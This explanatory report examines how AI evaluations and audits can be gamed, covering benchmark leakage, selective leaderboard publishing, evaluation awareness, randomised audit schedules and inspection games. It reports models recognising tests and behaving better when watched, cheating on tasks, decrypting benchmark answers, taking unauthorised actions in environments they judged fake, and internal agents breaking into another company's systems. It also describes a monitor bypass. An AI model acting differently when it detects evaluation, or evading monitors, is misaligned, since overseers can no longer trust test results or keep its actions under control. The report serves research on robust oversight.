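Secrecy affects a developer's behavior only through what the developer thinks may be tested. A developer that is sure evaluators care only about coding and mathematics will neglect everything else, even if the questions are secret. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are not always measurable or consistent. An evaluator could try to influence these beliefs by publishing a long list of areas it may test, but developers will eventually notice if it never tests some of them.

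Adding tasks is slow. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year. The evaluator also has to find out which tasks are missing. In the paper's model, it learns this from users, who are more likely to complain about worse failures. Real users can't complain about failures they don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong answer to a medical question, and complaints about a rare disaster would come too late.

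### Publishing only the best of many attempts

On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on past Arena questions and votes made models better at Arena-style questions, even though users supply new ones every day. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought little benefit on other tasks. This is evidence from a real model of the specialisation that Truong and colleagues simulated.

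Companies get such data by having models on the Arena, and those with more models there get more of it. Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of three identical models would score 9 points too high on average, and the best of 27 would score 22 too high. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because in one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain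 of about 50 points from testing 20.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. A developer may reasonably release the higher-scoring one, and part of the difference could be real. But its score will still be too high on average, because the version that comes first usually does so partly by luck.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions in testing at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and would benefit from stricter rules for its larger rivals, but the argument for publishing all scores doesn't depend on who makes it. The cap is weaker by itself, because a company that replaced its three versions every month could test 36 in a year.

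Another remedy is to let developers test privately as often as they like, then require each to name one version and count only the votes cast after that towards its published score. A lucky result in private testing would no longer raise the published score, but developers who tested more would still have the advantage of having seen more of the Arena's questions.

### Ways to renew a pool

Once a pool has leaked too much, the evaluator has to replace some or all of it. The main methods differ in how much outsiders can see.

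| Method | Why it limits leaks | What outsiders can inspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire and publish | Each question counts only once | Everything, after the test | Needs a steady supply of new questions |
| Partly public set | Developers can practise without using up the hidden part | The public part | The hidden part still wears out |
| Monthly replacement | Questions are too recent to be in the training data | Old questions, if published | New questions may be of the same kind |
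| Sequestered testing | Developers never see the questions | The method and the scores | Outsiders must trust the evaluator |

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, retires its problems after one use. It gave five AI systems ten unpublished problems in early October and released the problems, all the solutions and the referees' reports on 14 October. The next batch is due in January. The drawback is the small number of problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. It solved two more problems than the company's entry in the previous batch, but the new batch may have been easier.

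Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that contests on the platform Kaggle give feedback during development but base the final ranking on a separate hidden set. The separate set defeats the majority vote described earlier, because the contestant's score on it would fall back to 50 per cent. This protection lasts only while the final set is new, because if next year's contest reused it, contestants would start with last year's results.

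LiveBench, a public benchmark, updates its tasks every month using recent sources. Fresh questions prevent a model from reciting remembered answers, but a developer that expects similar puzzles can still specialise its model by training on puzzles. The theoretical model in *Strategic Evaluation* implies that the evaluator has to change the mix of tasks as well as the wording.

NIST's new programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), keeps its questions from developers. Organisations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests. The first three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*, cover controlling quantum dots (641 trials), checking genetic variants (10,000) and recognising public emergencies in images (3,000). NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

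AITE is still small. NIST (2026) issued a road map on 24 July that reports results from a single model, and it eventually aims to have hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on other data until there are many more tests.

Its rules on publication matter as much as its security, because a developer that could submit 27 versions and hide 26 of the scores would have the same advantage as on the Arena. The overview promises to post the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations behind them, which would prevent this. But the road map promises results only for each "eligible" model, without defining the word, and mentions no limit on repeated submissions. NIST should settle these rules before companies start competing for first place.

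### The case for public tests

AI rankings are already starting to rely more on hidden tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists MMLU-Pro among its "legacy" tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Since 27 October 2026, 60 per cent of its main index has come from tests that are private or have hidden answers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026).

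Secrecy has drawbacks that the game-theoretic model leaves out. Outsiders can't look for faulty questions, repeat the experiment, find out why a model failed, or tell whether the evaluator favours a client. In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues raise the concern about favouritism with regard to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to developers. Even if Scale AI never shares a question, the training data it sells may resemble its tests.

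Supporters of full openness argue that hiding any part of an evaluation invites bias and gives an advantage to those with access to it. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new tests. HELM is close to fully open, since it publishes nearly all its questions, model answers and scoring programs. But this approach needs a steady supply of new tests, and HELM has been slow to add them.

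Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private and publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT's questions are secret, for example, but its publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Readers can use a published design to challenge a test's purpose, but not to find wrong answers in its key.

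Checking hidden test questions requires someone who can read them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to inspect test items by hand where possible. Reviewers bound to confidentiality can inspect the questions while the pool is in use. Everyone else can do so once the evaluator retires and publishes them, unless they are too dangerous to release.

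## When the model recognises a test

A model may recognise that a conversation is a test even if the questions were drawn fairly from a hidden pool and its developer couldn't predict them. Suppose an evaluator has written 10,000 programming tests and a beacon value selects 100 of them. Each test has a 1 per cent chance of being selected, and nobody can predict the selection any better than that. But every test in the pool asks for the answer in a file called solution.py, which real users seldom do. A model that is more careful when a prompt contains that file name will be more careful in whichever 100 tests are selected.

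The file name comes from a real case in which Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. The model's reasoning relied largely on such cues, including exam-style wording and requests for a solution.py file. A large pool can also contain very few distinct situations. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one safety suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and the model had openly identified all three as tests.

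### Measuring recognition

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show the model a finished conversation and ask whether it was a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asks each model up to five questions about each conversation, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. The conversation's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Each model then gets an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 746 conversations, 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a higher AUROC than its predecessors.

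Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of production conversations. Many of those false alarms came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The two studies used different conversations, so their detection rates depend on the test and real conversations chosen as well as on the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies.

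A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider unprompted whether it is being tested, so researchers also look for spontaneous remarks about testing in its written reasoning. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 per cent from a version of GPT-5.5. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within months.

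If a model's output mentions being tested less often, the model may still recognise tests as often as before. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks in most of the open-weight models it covers. Yet *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined.

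Anthropic therefore inspects models' internal states as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model said it was being tested about as often as earlier models did. But Anthropic also used a tool that translates internal activity into plain language, and found cases where the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so. In some of these cases it behaved well, and in others it took an unauthorised action in an environment it regarded as fake. Most of the transcripts came from a set already flagged as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens overall.

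The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, does give one. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an automated investigator reads the internal evidence in each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. This 43 per cent isn't comparable with Apollo's, which counts written remarks. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

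### Effects on behaviour

Experiments that tell a model it is being tested give mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a quick study that peralice (2026) calls very tentative, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. *WARP*, a study of agents that use web browsers, found that an explicit test cue lowered the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral cue of the same length did not lower it.

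Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had little effect, but naming the test's purpose changed the model's success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between test and production.

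*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports this explanation with an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the conversation as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a single awareness rate whether a result is too good or too bad.

Recognising a test can also inflate a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. But Anthropic found that recognition had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, although the model mentioned significantly more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. Evaluators probably have to measure the effect separately for each model and test.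 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### How much a recognised test is worth

Suppose a model flags a share t of tests as tests and wrongly flags a share f of real conversations. In the worst case, it never fails in a conversation it has flagged and fails at a rate b in the others. Its failure rate is then (1 − t)b in tests and (1 − f)b in real use, so real use is worse by a factor of

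(1 − f) / (1 − t).

GPT-5.2's figures for standard tests are t = 0.989 and f = 0.0538, which make this factor 86. If t were 1, the tests would provide no information about real use.

A clean result becomes weaker evidence in the same way. An evaluator that runs 299 random tests and finds no failures would normally conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The table shows what the evaluator can conclude from the same result in the worst case, with f fixed at 5.38 per cent.

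| Tests flagged by the model | Tests not flagged, out of 299 | Upper limit on the failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 5.12% | 284 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 150 | 1.9% |
| 80% | 60 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98.9% | 3 | 86% |

In the last row, the evaluator would need about 25,800 clean tests to bring the limit back to 1 per cent. Better statistics can't avoid this. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a minimum error for any evaluator that sees only replies to randomly drawn tests. If one test in 1,000 passes for real use, then after 299 tests any method of estimating the failure rate will be wrong by at least 17 percentage points on average for at least one of two models, a safe one and one that always fails when it detects no test.

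Few models are likely to be that extreme. If a model fails a fifth as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, roughly the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, the factor falls from 86 to about 4.6. An AUROC can be used to estimate t roughly. If the scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 that flags 5 per cent of real conversations will flag about 54 per cent of tests. Its tests could then understate the failure rate by a factor of two.

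### Tests drawn from real use

The first row of the table comes from tests that OpenAI built from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took random conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.12 per cent of these replays as tests, about as often as it flagged real traffic. OpenAI has begun using the method alongside its other pre-release checks.

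The replays also predicted real behaviour fairly well. Williams and colleagues compared them with a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the replays were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2.

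The researchers attribute that miss mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. A test can therefore mislead even if the model can't recognise it. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a cybersecurity test that a model mistakes for real work but that doesn't resemble the job the model will eventually do.

Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests, and an unreleased model could do real damage on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate those systems' responses. They then gave a discriminator, a model used to tell real from simulated, one ending of each kind. At first, it misidentified the simulated ending as real 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy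 of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this discriminator over eight rounds, so a different or stronger one might still tell the endings apart.

An evaluator should also find out what gives a test away. For its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute collected its own staff's real coding sessions for comparison. This separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by its surroundings. If real users' requests look just as odd, the model will be equally suspicious in deployment, and the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by an artificial file system would not arise in deployment. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that implausible tasks mattered more than unrealistic settings in the open models it covered, so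 making the file system more realistic may be the wrong first step.

Replaying one company's conversations through another company's model can leave traces of the original model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regenerated up to the last nine messages of a conversation, but the original model's style still affected the scores. They recommend taking conversations from the same family of models. They also note that nobody has tested whether models answer honestly when asked to identify tests. A separate classifier helps because it isn't the model being evaluated, but if it finds no difference, the model under test might still find one.

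### Privacy and consent

Users' real conversations are the best source of realistic tests, but they are private. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details automatically. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Their main estimates therefore best describe the kinds of conversations they included, and a model might fail more often in the work that businesses give it.

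Outside evaluators rarely have even that much. They can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free access. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison between companies, but not for certifying a low failure rate.

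Users who let a developer use their conversations to improve a model haven't necessarily agreed to let strangers read them. Instead of publishing the conversations, the developer can commit to the list of eligible ones, use a beacon value to select from it, and publish only failure counts. A few reviewers bound to confidentiality can check the selected conversations. Before the beacon value appears, the developer should declare any conversations it deleted because users withdrew consent, as it would declare lost logs.

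### Proving the draw without marking the tests

A public draw can reveal which conversations are tests. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 realistic conversations and wants to send 200 of them to a public AI service over 30 days through ordinary accounts. If anyone could compute the numbers of the selected conversations and their sending times on the first day, the developer could look for those conversations in its traffic and handle them differently, even if the model didn't recognise them as tests.

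The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the draw secret and proving it later. It publishes commitments to the 2,000 conversations and to a secret value, waits for a beacon value, and computes the selection and the times from both values. As each reply arrives, it publishes a salted commitment to the reply so that it can't alter the reply afterwards. It reveals the secret value only after the last reply. Outsiders can then recompute the selection and check that there are exactly 200 committed replies.

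If the evaluator revealed each day's tests that evening, the developer could learn the accounts and writing style from the first few and use them to find the rest. If a serious failure can't wait 30 days, the evaluator can report it to the developer privately, stop using that account, and keep the rest of the selection secret. The 30-day delay doesn't hide payment details or unusual patterns of use, so the accounts have to look ordinary.

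Even after 30 days, the evaluator should disclose only the selected conversations' numbers and show the text only to confidential reviewers. A model trained on published tests might recognise the rest of the pool.

Replays don't need this secrecy, because the developer usually runs them and knows they are tests. If the developer commits to replies for the whole pool before the beacon value appears, as in R²esPIR, the draw can be public immediately.

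## Choosing when and whom to audit

A developer may know when an evaluator is coming even if it can't predict which questions or records the evaluator will select. It can follow the rules for a week and then return to its usual practice. An evaluator that oversees several companies also has to decide which to visit.

### The inspection game

Economists study this problem as an *inspection game*. Suppose that each month a developer decides whether to obey a rule on monitoring its AI agents, and an evaluator decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. A developer that breaks the rule gains $1 million if it isn't caught and loses a net $4 million if it is. An undetected violation does $2 million of harm, which the evaluator counts as its own loss. An inspection costs the evaluator $200,000 and always catches a violation in time to prevent that harm. The table gives results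 in millions of dollars, with the developer's first.

| | Evaluator inspects | Evaluator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Developer violates | −4, −0.2 | 1, −2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer expects an inspection, it complies, and the evaluator would then save money by not inspecting. If the developer expects no inspection, it violates, and the evaluator would then do better to inspect. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, in which each party chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

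Let p be the chance of an inspection and v the chance of a violation. The developer gains (1 − p) − 4p on average by violating and zero by complying, so it is indifferent when p = 0.2. The evaluator loses 0.2 by inspecting, whether or not there is a violation, and 2v on average by not inspecting, so it is indifferent when v = 0.1. The evaluator therefore inspects one month in five, and the developer violates one month in ten.

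Suppose a new law raises the developer's loss from $4 million to $9 million. The inspection rate falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, but the violation rate stays at 10 per cent. If the heavier penalty made the developer violate less often, inspections would rarely find anything, and the evaluator would inspect less until violating was as attractive as before.

The violation rate depends on the evaluator's own costs and benefits. If an inspection cost half as much, the rate would fall to 5 per cent. A larger penalty also reduces violations if the evaluator receives some of it. An evaluator that kept $4 million from each fine would gain $6 million by catching a violation, and the rate would fall to 3.3 per cent. But this arrangement would pay evaluators for their findings, which the AI Evaluator Forum rightly rules out.

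*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to training. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, chooses which answers to check. In equilibrium, punishing the solver more severely reduces auditing and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. Penalising the auditor for checking good answers raises that share. If the auditor gains 10 points for each bad answer it catches and loses 1 point for each audit, the solver gives bad answers 10 per cent of the time. If the auditor loses another 2 points whenever it audits a good answer, that rises to 25 per cent. A regulator that criticises its inspectors for every clean result may have the same effect.

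Players who adjust gradually may never settle at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept changing the rewards during training and reported up to 52 per cent fewer hallucinations in programming tasks than their best baseline.

### Publishing the inspection rate

The result changes if the evaluator can commit to a published inspection rate. Suppose it commits to inspecting 21 per cent of months, chosen at random. A violation would then cost the developer $50,000 on average, so it complies every month. The evaluator spends an average of $42,000 a month, whereas in the mixed equilibrium it loses $200,000. A larger penalty now also lowers the inspection rate needed to deter the developer. With a loss of $9 million, 11 per cent is enough.

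The promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once the developer complies every month, each inspection looks pointless, and an understaffed evaluator will be tempted to skip some. A VRF schedule makes the promise credible because outsiders can later check whether the evaluator skipped a visit.

The published rate also needs a margin for error, because the evaluator has to estimate what the developer stands to gain. If the true gain were $2 million, deterrence would require inspections in a third of months, so a rate of 21 per cent would be too low.

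*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which compliance is a matter of degree. People ask an AI operator to remove their data's influence from a trained model, the operator chooses how thoroughly to do so, and an auditor chooses how many tests to run. The auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of tests first, because it could announce the number it would have chosen anyway.

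Compliance can still get worse if the auditor cares mainly about collecting fines and saving costs. It then commits to fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator removes the data less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues conclude that regulators should reconsider undisclosed and unannounced audits. This conclusion goes further than their model, in which the auditor discloses how much it will test but not when. An evaluator can publish its rate of 21 per cent and keep the dates secret.

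### Random dates and safe periods

How well a random schedule deters violations depends on its restrictions. The table compares five ways to schedule an average of four visits a year, assuming each visit can reveal only that month's violations.

| Rule | Chance of a visit in a given month | Months a year known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Every third month, on published dates | 0 or 100% | 8 |
| Independent draw every month | 33% | 0 |
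| Random, with one free month after each visit | 0 in the free month, then 50% | 4 |
| Random, with two free months after each visit | 0 in the free months, then 100% | 8 |
| One visit a quarter, in a random month | 33%, 50%, then 100%; 0 after the visit | 4 on average |

A guaranteed interval between visits gives staff time to recover, but the developer then knows when it can safely break the rule. With four visits a year and two free months after each, no randomness remains.

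Independent draws avoid this problem, but the visits may be badly spaced. There is a 9 per cent chance of no visit in a given six months, and a 0.8 per cent chance of none all year. One visit a quarter guarantees coverage, but a developer visited in January knows it won't be visited again until April. The evaluator can prevent this by continuing to draw after the visit, with a 21 per cent chance of another visit each month. This adds less than one visit a year on average.

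*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor that checks four of those rounds. If the firm knows which four, it can report honestly in them and overstate the figure by five percentage points in the other eight without ever being caught. Choosing the rounds at random doesn't prevent this if the auditor reveals them in advance.

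The simulation also includes an auditor that checks two scheduled rounds. If a result looks suspicious, it also checks every later round. The firm reports honestly in the two scheduled rounds and overstates its figure in the other ten, so the extra checks never begin.

When the auditor kept its four random rounds secret, it caught the firm in all 30 simulations, whether the firm overstated its figure every time or only in the rounds it guessed were safe. But the firm was easy to catch because both strategies involved cheating in at least eight rounds. A firm that cheated in only one round would have a 33 per cent chance of being caught, rising to 58 per cent if it cheated in two. Burnat and Davidson don't model gains or penalties, so the benchmark can't show which strategy a real firm would prefer.

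Secret dates also don't stop a firm from hiding an overstatement by using a small sample. In another simulation, the firm bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widens the auditor's margin for chance error from about 3 points to 10, so a five-point overstatement passes even if the auditor checks every round. A minimum sample size prevents this but also flags firms that really have few cases.

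### The cost of a no-repeat rule

Evaluators may want to spread audits fairly by promising not to visit any company twice in a year. Suppose there are 12 companies and the evaluator visits one each month. The company visited in January is safe from another visit for 11 months, the one visited in February for ten, and so on. Altogether, the companies know they are safe in 66 of 144 company-months, or 46 per cent of the time. No penalty can deter them during those months, because the chance of detection is zero. The last company also knows exactly when its visit will come.

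If all 12 companies stay in every draw, each always has a 1 in 12 chance of a visit, so a loss of more than 11 times the gain deters violations all year. But any given company has a 35 per cent chance of no visit during the year. An evaluator that wants to see every company can schedule an annual review for each and add random visits from which no company is exempt.

MLPerf, MLCommons' set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, has a milder version of the no-repeat rule. Its inference rules allow up to two audits in each round of results. For the first, the organisers draw a company at random and then one of its eligible systems. The review committee can choose the second from nominations, for instance because a result looks unexpectedly good. The random draw excludes systems equivalent to one audited in the previous round, so a company that has just been audited knows that the same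 hardware can't be drawn in the next round, although the committee can still choose it.

Drawing companies before systems also means that a company can make a system with a doubtful result less likely to be selected by submitting more systems. If 20 companies take part, a company's only system has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, but each of ten systems from one company has a 1 in 200 chance.

### Field evidence

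Pollution data show that inspected parties can behave differently when they know the inspection schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors run only once every six days, on dates published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), by the economist Eric Zou, used satellite measurements to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the same places, and found that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

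The gap is only 1.6 per cent partly because it is an average that includes traffic and other sources that hardly respond to monitoring. The result is good evidence that predictable dates change behaviour, because the six-day cycle has no other obvious connection with pollution. It doesn't show how much pollution would fall if the dates were secret.

Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

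For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. It supports making auditors independent and checking their work, but provides little evidence about the effect of surprise.

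*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes another Gujarat experiment, in which extra random inspections achieved much less. Plants that received them complied only slightly more. The researchers estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The regulator often knew where the worst polluters were, and it seldom punished minor violations. An AI evaluator that has specific suspicions should likewise investigate them, and use random visits where it has none.

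Brazil's experience suggests that sanctions matter. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others being audited again. Past audits reduced corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to officials' greater fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences. Every eligible municipality faced the lottery, so the comparison measures the effect of having been audited, not of unpredictability.

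### Timing inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The developer knows when such a test is coming, and the test may come too late. Apollo Research argues that such testing couldn't have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

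Evaluators working inside the company can look earlier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, with a focus on models that covertly work against their developers. Many such claims apply at all times. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors cover every internal agent, an evaluator can pick random hours from the past month and check whether the monitors covered all agent activity during those hours. Evaluators can also randomly select intermediate versions of a model to test, because a worrying tendency may appear during training and be hard to see in the final version.

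Surprise arrivals matter less when auditors stay for a long time, but the company can still know in advance when it won't be audited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. If nobody replaces them, OpenAI will know from the start when the scrutiny ends. OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can at least learn which periods and systems it covered.

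GovAI recommends continuous assessment, as in US nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Where that isn't yet feasible, GovAI prefers regular reviews, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. It points out that only the developer can see many of these events, so the evaluator depends on the developer to report them. Visits arranged only when both sides agree are weaker still, because a developer may invite evaluators when it expects good news.

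The Gujarat experiment suggests randomising the evaluators as well as the dates. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. Where more than one is qualified to examine a system, a random draw could decide which one does, and a second organisation could repeat part of the work. The draw would prevent a developer from steering its most sensitive system towards the evaluator it considers most lenient.

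### What the law allows

The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lets national authorities make unannounced on-site inspections and obtain product samples under a cover identity. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets them use both powers remotely for AI systems. It gives the same powers to the European Commission's AI Office when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as with many chatbots.

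The AI Act's procedure for evaluating general-purpose models themselves is less suited to surprise, because the Commission must send the developer a request for access that states its reasons and sets a deadline. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, but those evaluators depend on the developer for access, so they can't easily test the models unannounced.

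US state laws give evaluators less support. GovAI notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance. Because the developer hires the auditor, the two can agree on a convenient date. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and neither gives officials a general right to inspect a developer without notice.

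More legislation may follow, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). In the meantime, US evaluators can ask for random audit dates in their contracts. A contract under the Illinois law could include one scheduled audit and a published chance of another visit each month.

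### The case for notice

Unannounced inspections are standard practice in nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, according to GovAI, because the developer may have to vet the visitors, give them managed laptops, set up access to its systems and find staff to supervise them. Staff may also have to drop other work for interviews, and a visit might require the company to pause or change a large training run. Developers that take part voluntarily may refuse such terms.

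Surprise also adds little when the developer can't easily change what the evaluator will examine. In March 2026 METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, by agreement with the company. METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the traffic bypassed the monitors entirely. Advance notice doesn't help a developer hide a flaw it doesn't know about. Notice matters more for things people can tidy up, such as documents, staff behaviour and the permissions given to agents.

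### Announcing the visit but not the target

An evaluator can compromise by announcing the date of a visit but randomly selecting what to examine at the last moment. The developer arranges vetting, laptops and staff in advance. Once the evaluators are in the building, they use a new beacon value to select the systems they will examine.

International nuclear inspections use a similar arrangement. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's model Additional Protocol, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location. If they are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice.

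How well this works depends on what the developer can fix between the announcement and the draw. Suppose the developer runs 20 internal agent systems, ten of which break the monitoring rule, and the evaluator will examine two at random. A surprise visit has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If the developer can fix five systems during the notice period, that chance falls to 45 per cent. If only five systems broke the rule to begin with, the same repairs reduce the chance from 45 per cent to zero. The developer can also undo the repairs once the evaluator leaves.

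Hiding the target therefore helps against violations that are widespread or slow to fix, but not against a few that the developer can quickly correct. Examining past conduct addresses this problem. If the developer commits to its agent logs every day, it can't change its May logs after an audit is announced in June. Brazil's lotteries had a similar advantage because the auditors examined money that officials had already spent.

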